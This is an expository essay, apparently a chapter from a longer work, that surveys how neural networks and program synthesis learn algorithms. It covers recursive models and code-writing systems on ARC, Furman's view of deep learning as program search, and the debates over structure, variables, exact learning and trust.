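In 2025 two very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC by repeatedly updating a continuous state. Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million weights and two parts, one updating quickly and the other slowly, an idea borrowed from the brain. They reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles.

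Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this to a single network with two layers, called the Tiny Recursive Model. It keeps the question *x*, its current answer *y* and a working state *z*, all as vectors. In one cycle it updates the state six times and then the answer once:

`z ← net(x, y, z)`

`y ← net(y, z)`

Three cycles make one improvement step, and the model takes up to 16 steps, so it runs the same small network up to 336 times. An argmax then turns *y* into a grid. With 7 million weights, the model scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025. The larger Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored 40.3% and 5.0%. The smaller model also beat most language models of the time, but not Grok-4, which scored 66.7% and 16.0%.

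Repetition helped on Sudoku. After training on 1,000 very hard puzzles, a version of the Tiny Recursive Model solved 87.4% of 423,000 others, while the Hierarchical Reasoning Model solved 55%. When Jolicoeur-Martineau computed gradients through only the last two updates, as Wang and colleagues had done, accuracy fell to 56.5%. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) combined several further changes to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and raised its accuracy on these puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. A short conventional program that tries digits and backtracks solves all of these puzzles.

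Independent analyses found that most of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's gains on ARC came from something other than its two-speed design. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC contests, described in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* how it retested the model on hidden puzzles and removed parts of it in turn. The model scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to the summary *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*. The two-speed design raised accuracy by only about three points, from 35.7% to 39.0%, while training the model to correct its answer over several rounds raised it from 19% to 39%.

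These networks learn ARC rules with a separate vector for each puzzle, which training adjusts along with the weights. The training data include the test puzzles' example pairs, but the networks don't receive a puzzle's examples as input when they answer. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the vector is the only link between the examples and the test grid. This vector serves the same purpose as the one in the Latent Program Network, but a new puzzle requires more training.

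*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested how much each part contributed. Replacing a puzzle's vector with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. Voting over 1,000 recoloured, rotated or otherwise altered copies of each puzzle added almost 11 points. The model reached most of its final accuracy after the first improvement step, so further steps contributed little when the trained model ran on ARC.

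An ordinary transformer can match these scores with similar training. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The model learned a vector for each puzzle, and its training data included the test puzzles' examples. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. This suggests that most of the recursive networks' ARC scores come from training on each puzzle's examples.

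### How systems solve the puzzles in 2026

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search over a library of handmade grid operations. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this approach dominated for three more years. By 2024, systems that only wrote programs and systems that only produced answers directly each reached about 40%, and every top entry combined the two methods, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). The 2025 contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, where the winning entry reached 24%. It generated new training puzzles and gave a language model with four billion weights extra training on each test puzzle.

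Yi-Chia Chen raised the winning score to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). All the winning systems ran offline.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems of 2026, which relies heavily on written code and scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Several copies of an open language model separately write and test programs for each puzzle. Another stage inspects their solutions and can revise the output grids, so the final answer may not come directly from a program. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices. One of the submissions he selected for the ARC-AGI-2 contest used weights trained by reinforcement learning.

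*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a system that first explores the puzzle and summarises what it finds. Language models then write Python functions, and the system ranks these by how many of the example grids they reproduce exactly. RobustFill also filtered its candidate programs by checking them against the examples, but the candidates here are much better. If several functions give the same test grid, the system keeps only the highest-ranked one, so that its few permitted answers are all different.

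Search without a neural network has improved too. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a symbolic program search that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Small networks trained from scratch have also advanced. Faisal mentions one with 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

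### Writing down the rules of a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces fixed puzzles with small video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a baseline set by first-time human players. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.33% on the public games in July.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the same model's score to 95.35% without changing its weights. Their system has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves by running it. For games that scored below 80, they reran the model at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. With two Claude models, the system reached about 99%.

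Models can also raise these scores without written rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it grew too long. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning and 70.3% in the standard setup. Programs may therefore help partly by serving as memory. A program also gives a definite prediction for each move, so the model can find out which of its rules is wrong.

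### Why language models became the usual program writers

RobustFill needed a custom language, a custom generator of training tasks and hundreds of millions of random programs, and it could only edit strings. A language model has already learned Python from existing code, so it can start on a new kind of task without a specially designed language. Li and colleagues chose Llama3.1 partly because it had been trained on source code. They argue that a restricted language always rules out some programs that people need, and instead gave their model a library of useful Python functions.

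A language model also makes search more practical, because it can start with programs that suit the examples. By 2025 many systems also used feedback on failed programs to improve them in small, repeated steps, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls a refinement loop. For example, a model can run its program, find which cells of the grid are wrong, and rewrite the faulty line.

In TerpreT, gradients were meant to give the same kind of guidance, but gradient descent often got stuck among mixtures of programs. A refinement loop keeps each program discrete. Gradient descent trains the network that writes the programs, on very large amounts of text and code, but is not used to choose the instructions of any one program. The search still tests each program against examples, so the ambiguity that arose in FlashFill with "IBM" and "POPL" remains.

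## The argument over trusting algorithms learned in continuous weights

Language models that write code have made discrete programs easy to get, so anyone who leaves an algorithm in real-valued weights needs a reason. Researchers have offered several, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Reasons to learn in weights

The most common reason for learning algorithms in continuous weights is that searching through discrete programs takes too much computation. In principle, a learner could identify any grid controller from its traces by trying machines in order of size, but Papazov and colleagues point out that the time and memory this takes grow exponentially with the size of the controller. Their hand-written binary adder has 11 states and reads four symbols. Each entry in its rule table gives a next state, a symbol to write and one of five moves, so there are more than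 10^90 possible tables. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once instead of trying tables one by one, and in one run it produced an adder that passed the strict test after 400,000 training steps.

A gradient helps only if following it leads to a good solution. In the TerpreT tests it often did not, probably because of local optima like those in the parity chain. Papazov and colleagues' controllers were easier to train because the traces gave them a correct action to imitate at every step.

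With learning in weights, people also don't have to design a programming language first. Li and colleagues argued that any restricted language rules out some programs that people need, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) adds that a symbolic language designed by humans may limit a system's performance. But network designers make similar choices. The grid, the five moves and the column numbering in transformers all build in knowledge about the task. And a language model that writes Python doesn't need a new language for each task either.

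Perception is a stronger reason. Gaunt and colleagues trained a program and a digit reader together from pictures labelled only with sums, which a solver that needs symbols as input could not have done. György and colleagues make a similar case for ordinary language. A person told that all buildings have windows concludes that a house has windows, while a formal system must also be told that a house is a building. György and colleagues think learning is the only practical way to handle language because people phrase things in endlessly different ways. But errors in interpreting the language carry into the answer. They cite one system for translating mathematical statements into a formal language that was right 76% of the time on familiar material and 46% on unfamiliar material.

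If training favours simple procedures, a network that fits short examples will probably be right on long ones too. Papazov and colleagues found some evidence for this, since most of their larger controllers avoided the spurious rules that fit every short trace. But most of the Neural GPU multipliers that fitted their training examples failed on longer numbers, which is evidence against it. Any preference for simple procedures must therefore depend heavily on the design of the network and its training.

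### Deep learning as a search for programs

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues for a much more general preference of this kind. He hypothesizes that deep learning works because it is a tractable search for simple programs, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. In Kant's terms this would be program induction. Furman says that many researchers at leading AI companies already believe something similar. *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* had proposed a more hedged version.

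Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is an ideal method of prediction. It considers every program that reproduces the data so far and lets them all vote on what comes next, with shorter programs counting for more:

`weight of a program = 2^(−its length in bits)`

The programs "square the input" and "square the input, but output 7 if it is 24" both fit Alice's pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81). If the first takes 10 bits to write and the second takes 30, the first gets 2^20 times the weight, so for an input of 24 the method favors 576 over 7 by about a million to one. On any sequence of data, the method's total error exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant that depends on the predictor's complexity. But nobody can run the method, because no algorithm can determine which programs will ever produce an output, and even simplified versions take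 exponential time.

Furman's direct evidence comes from inside trained networks. One example is the circular algorithm for modular addition, which a network learned from questions and answers alone. Another comes from InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, in which researchers found neurons that respond to cars and get their input from neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Those part detectors in turn depend on detectors for edges and curves, which the network also uses for many other objects.

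Furman also argues from a well-known experiment in which researchers trained an image network on correctly labelled photographs, and it did well on new ones. When they trained the same network on randomly assigned labels, it memorised them all. It could therefore have memorised the correct labels too, but with those it learned something more general. He argues that this is because a short program can produce the correct labels, whereas random labels can only be stored in a table.

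Another argument concerns the number of weights. To approximate every smooth function of *d* inputs to within an error ε, a broad class of methods needs at least roughly

`ε^(−d/r)`

parameters, where *r* measures how smooth the functions are. With an error of 0.1 and *r* = 2, that is 100,000 parameters for 10 inputs and 10^50 for 100 inputs. An image can have a million inputs, yet networks of practical size classify images well, so the functions people want must have special structure. Furman thinks they are built up from simple steps. In support, he cites theorems about particular functions that a deep network can represent with a modest number of neurons, while a shallow one needs exponentially many.

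All of this fits the hypothesis but does not establish it. Furman acknowledges that networks with a clearly legible algorithm are rare. He compares the rest to a microprocessor running a video game, where someone probing individual transistors would never find the program. The comparison is a fair reason not to treat illegible networks as counterexamples, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

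### The gaps Furman admits

Nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. Programs change in discrete steps, but a network's scores change smoothly with its weights. As the weights move gradually from carrying out one program to carrying out another, there is no obvious point where the first program stops and the second begins.

The leaky adder loses a carry after about 690 mixed pairs with a leak of 0.1%, after about 70 with 1%, and after about 7 with 10%. Any line between versions that have learned addition slightly imperfectly and versions that haven't learned it would be arbitrary, even though it seems natural to put a leak of 0.1% in the first group and a leak of 50% in the second. Requiring exact learning gives a sharp line at a leak of zero, but nothing in particular makes gradient descent stop at exactly that value.

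Furman proposes starting from the idea that many different weights can give the same behaviour. For example, if some neurons never fire, the network acts like a smaller one without them, and their weights can change freely. The effective size of the network's program can therefore depend on the values of the weights, even though their number is fixed. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, studies regions where different weights give the same behaviour.

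The other gap is why gradient descent should find good programs. It follows the local slope, whereas Solomonoff induction compares all programs at once. Furman suggests that simple solutions occupy large regions of the weight space where the loss is flat, and that training tends to stay in such a region once it reaches one. The established theory is about Bayesian learning, which weighs every possible setting of the weights, so it doesn't directly cover gradient descent, which follows one path. Furman describes his account of gradient descent's path as speculative.

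### What readers disputed

Some readers' objections narrowed the hypothesis. One reader recalled an experiment in which a network had to classify several simple pictures and report only whether the number of positive answers was odd. Training stopped working at about four pictures, but it worked with up to 20 when the network also received the correct answer for each picture. A short program solves this task for any number of pictures, but gradient descent did not find it. Similarly, training a network to multiply four-digit numbers succeeded only after someone supplied the running totals.

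Furman agreed and gave a harder case. A pseudorandom function is a short program whose outputs look random. Gradient descent cannot learn such functions in a reasonable time, because any method that did would break modern cryptography. Solomonoff induction, or an ideal Bayesian learner, would find them easily. Gradient descent can therefore prefer simple programs only among those it can reach in small steps, and nobody has yet described which programs those are without relying on the training results.

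A reader who had studied program synthesis for a doctorate thought the hypothesis amounted to calling programs fancy curves. Furman answered that fitting a polynomial searches a narrow family of functions chosen in advance, whereas a deep network can express almost any efficient computation. Another reader suggested that Furman really meant simple functions, since a lookup table and the circular algorithm generalise equally well if they give the same answers. Furman replied that gradient descent updates a network's weights, so two networks with identical outputs can change differently in further training. The second reader also noted that the choice of architecture affects generalisation, which is hard to explain by a preference for simplicity alone.

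Furman describes programs as compositions of small pieces that each take a few inputs, which leads to Boolean circuits, or networks of logic gates. A reader pointed out that circuits are not a complete model of computation, and Furman agreed that one needs a family of circuits, one for each input length, and a rule for generating them. This matters a lot for length generalisation, because adding longer numbers requires the rule that produces the next larger circuit. Furman's two main examples, the transformer for modular addition and the image network, both take inputs of a fixed size, so they show that training can find a circuit but not that it can find the rule.

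### Structure and variables

The case against networks as symbol processors is older than deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This would be expected if thoughts were made of parts that can change places. If each thought were a single unit or pattern with no parts, it would be a coincidence, since a person could learn one sentence without the other, as from a phrase book. Because networks of the time did not represent thoughts with such parts, Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind could not be such a network, except in the sense that a network might implement a symbol system.

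They also argued that a Turing machine can get more tape without a change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections and therefore the machine itself. This objection does not apply to the Neural Turing Machine, whose external memory can gain rows without new weights, or to the unlimited grid that Papazov and colleagues use.

The best reply about structure is that training can create it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this with a scheme from 1990 for storing structure in numbers. Suppose *cats* is (1, 0) and *dogs* is (0, 1). Adding the vectors gives (1, 1) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so the order is lost. Now let (1, 0) stand for the subject position and (0, 1) for the object position. Multiply each number in a word's vector by each number in its position's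 vector, and add the resulting tables:

```
cats chase dogs:  [1 0; 0 1]
dogs chase cats:  [0 1; 1 0]
```

This leaves out the verb, which works in the same way. McCoy and colleagues fitted vectors of this form to the internal vectors of several networks, including seven language models. When they replaced the original vectors with the fitted ones, the networks' behaviour hardly changed. The replacement reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language.

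They could also edit a single part. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for *polite* attached to the object and added the one for *polite* attached to the subject. The model then usually responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 inside the model usually changed its answer from −14 to −34. On average across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time.

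Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all this and say that the network merely implements a symbol system. That would count against the network in a debate about the mind but in its favor in a debate about trust, because people want an adder that implements the carry machine exactly. However, success rates of 90% to 98% show only that structure is present, not whether the model processes it without error.

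### Copying an odd number

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus devised a test of the complaint about variables. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), he holds that people represent relationships between variables and extend them freely to new values, while standard networks do not naturally extend them beyond the kind of input they trained on. In his test, a learner must copy binary numbers, but all the training numbers are even, so the last digit is always 0. Marcus reported in 1998 that people have no trouble copying odd numbers afterwards, while simple feedforward networks fail, according to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021).

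Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. The training numbers are all even, so the last input digit is always 0 and the weights leading from it never change. Meanwhile, the weights leading to the last output digit are trained to produce 0. If the unchanged weights start at zero, the network copies 00111 (7) as 00110 (6).

*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) describes a fix for networks that learn to copy even numbers but fail on odd ones. A convolutional network applies the same five weights at every position, so what it learns about copying the other digits also applies to the last digit. Trained only on even numbers, it copies odd numbers correctly and works on numbers of any length.

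*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016) proves Marcus's point more generally, and *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) illustrates it with two-letter words. Suppose AA, GG, LL and MM are good, and AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people say that YY is good and YZ is bad. Suppose also that each letter has its own input unit, and that Y and Z are swapped in the second position only. The training words stay the same, because none of them contains Y or Z, but YY becomes YZ. A learner that treats all input units alike can therefore score the two words differently only because of its random starting weights. Giving the letters overlapping codes helps somewhat, because the code for Y then contains features that the network has trained on.

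The objection therefore applies to networks that need weights they never trained, and weight sharing removes that need. Papazov and colleagues' controllers use the same matrices in every cell of the grid, so the 5,000th digit requires no untrained weights. A transformer with a separate vector for each position has the problem Marcus described as soon as a number is longer than those it trained on. But weight sharing works because a designer already knew that every column of a sum follows the same rule, and so supplied part of the algorithm.

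### Chollet's case for discrete search

François Chollet, who created ARC, describes a deep network as a smooth curve fitted to data, which is reliable between its training examples but not far from them. In 2017 he gave sorting as an example of an algorithm that is extremely hard for a deep network to learn. He sees discrete program search as the natural complement, since it can work from a few examples and a program runs exactly. The search's weakness is that the number of candidate programs explodes, so he proposes using networks to guide it.

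Networks can do more than the picture of a curve suggests. Cai and colleagues proved that some trained networks sort correctly in the same year that Chollet gave his example. But those networks learned from execution traces and acted on exact symbols stored outside the network, so the systems were already partly discrete. On ARC, predicting answers directly and writing programs each solved puzzles that the other missed. Systems in which language models write and test code are close to what Chollet proposed, but a network with general training now does much of the search, without a special language for the puzzles.

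### Right on average and right every time

György and colleagues make no claim about what networks can represent. They object to the goal of training. Ordinary machine learning aims for a low average error on inputs drawn from some distribution:

`average error = E[error on x]`

Exact learning aims for a low error on the worst input:

`exact-learning error = max over x of (error on x)`

A learner can have a very low average error and still fail completely on the worst-case error. Suppose the task is to compare two 32-bit numbers, and the rule is either "the left number is at least as large as the right" or "the left number is larger". The two rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens for one random pair in 4.3 billion. A million random examples have a 0.02% chance of including an equal pair.

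György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about two billion random examples, every learner will fail to identify at least one of the two rules at least a quarter of the time. This is true even though both rules are simple, each answer comes up about half the time, and every pair of numbers is equally likely to appear in training. In cases like this, no learner that relies on random examples can avoid a shortcut.

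A learner with a built-in preference for one rule could avoid the problem for that rule, but most learners have no such preference. Swapping the two numbers and then swapping the answers "yes" and "no" turns "at least as large" into "larger". A feedforward network trained by gradient descent treats the input digits alike and the two answers alike, so it cannot favour either rule until it has seen an equal pair. György and colleagues extend the result to transformers. As in the argument about YY and YZ, a learner without preferences has to get the missing information from its data.

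Training can even damage an exact solution. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem exactly, but stopped solving it exactly after training on examples of the problem. The usual loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about typical examples, so training can move the boundary between answers away from the correct place.

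One proposal is to choose the examples instead of drawing them at random. A classifier that draws its boundary as far as possible from all examples can learn any rule of this type from a well-chosen set of at most 2*d* + 2, where *d* is the number of input digits. For two 32-bit numbers, that is 130 examples instead of billions. But someone who knows the rule has to choose them, and the set depends on the learner, so the same examples would probably fail with an ordinary network.

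They also suggest teaching the model the reasoning steps. They trained a transformer on small logic puzzles with written reasoning and tested it on puzzles generated in a different way. Earlier transformers, trained to answer without reasoning steps, had done badly when the puzzles changed like this. This one got 99.9% right, which is excellent but not exact.

The strongest reply to György and colleagues is that exactness may not matter in practice. They acknowledge that ordinary training, with data added wherever a model fails, may eventually remove every mistake people care about. The failures they cite come from language models of 2025 and earlier, and models have improved greatly since. György and colleagues respond that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once people give systems enough power to cause a catastrophe.

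The disagreement is about whether the inputs that matter resemble the test inputs. If real inputs were random, people would probably never notice the leaky adder's mistakes. But adding 1 to a long string of 1s is ordinary, for instance when a counter reaches the end of its range, and an attacker would look for such inputs.

### A written program can be wrong too

Comparing a learned network with a program already known to be correct is unfair, because synthesizers also have to infer their programs from examples. The first-letter program for "IBM" and "POPL" and some of the ARC programs fitted every example but were wrong. The theorem of György and colleagues applies to every learner, so a synthesizer given a million random comparisons can't distinguish "at least as large" from "larger" either. Preferring the shorter program hardly helps, because the two differ by a single character.

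Once learning is over, a written program has some advantages over a network. Someone can read it, notice the sign `>`, and ask what should happen when the numbers are equal. A checker can compare two candidate programs and find an input on which they differ, such as 5 and 5, and the user can then choose between them with one more example. The program also applies its rule the same way to every input, so if the rule is right, no rare combination of digits will cause an error. A network can come close to this only if its designers make it round its state or training happens to make the state nearly exact.

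These advantages shrink as programs grow, because someone still has to inspect the written program or prove it correct. A person can check the program for abbreviating names at a glance, but few people could check thousands of lines of code written by a language model, so most would have to rely on tests.

### Grounds for trust

People who trust a learned algorithm do so for different reasons, and each reason excludes different errors.

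Random tests rule out frequent errors on inputs like those tested. If a system passes 1,000 random tests, its failure rate on such inputs is probably below 0.3%, because a system that failed 0.3% of the time would pass all 1,000 only 5% of the time. Random tests on long inputs also rule out simple memorisation, since a random 2,000-bit sum will not have appeared in training. They give almost no evidence about inputs that random sampling rarely produces, which is how the Neural GPU's failures on long carries went unnoticed.

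Structured tests rule out the errors their designers anticipated. Papazov and colleagues' repeated-digit sums revealed errors in binary adders that had passed every random test. But the same sums would miss the leak in the carry machine, and for grid machines no test length is enough in general.

An explanation of the mechanism can rule out whole types of procedure. Once Nanda and colleagues had found the circular algorithm, for example, they could rule out that the trained network relied only on stored answers. An explanation also shows where to test. Someone who finds a small leak in the weights can calculate how many mixed pairs in a row will cause an error, then write a sum that contains that many. But explanations of networks are usually approximate, so they can miss a small leak.

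A proof about an extracted program rules out every error in that program on valid inputs, provided that the statement proved is the one people wanted. Papazov and colleagues proved that their extracted machines behave like hand-written experts, so the machines would share any mistake in an expert. Applying the proof to the network takes further assumptions, but people can avoid these by running the extracted machine instead of the network. Gradient descent is then used only to find the program, so nobody has to trust the weights.

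György and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in systems where a network guides a search through formal proofs. Poor guidance makes the search take longer, but the proof checker still rejects wrong proofs.

This arrangement needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. Addition has one, but reading handwriting doesn't, because nobody can write a formula for which pen strokes make a 7. In a system that reads handwritten sums, someone could prove that the addition is correct for numbers of any length, but could only measure by testing how often the system misreads a digit.
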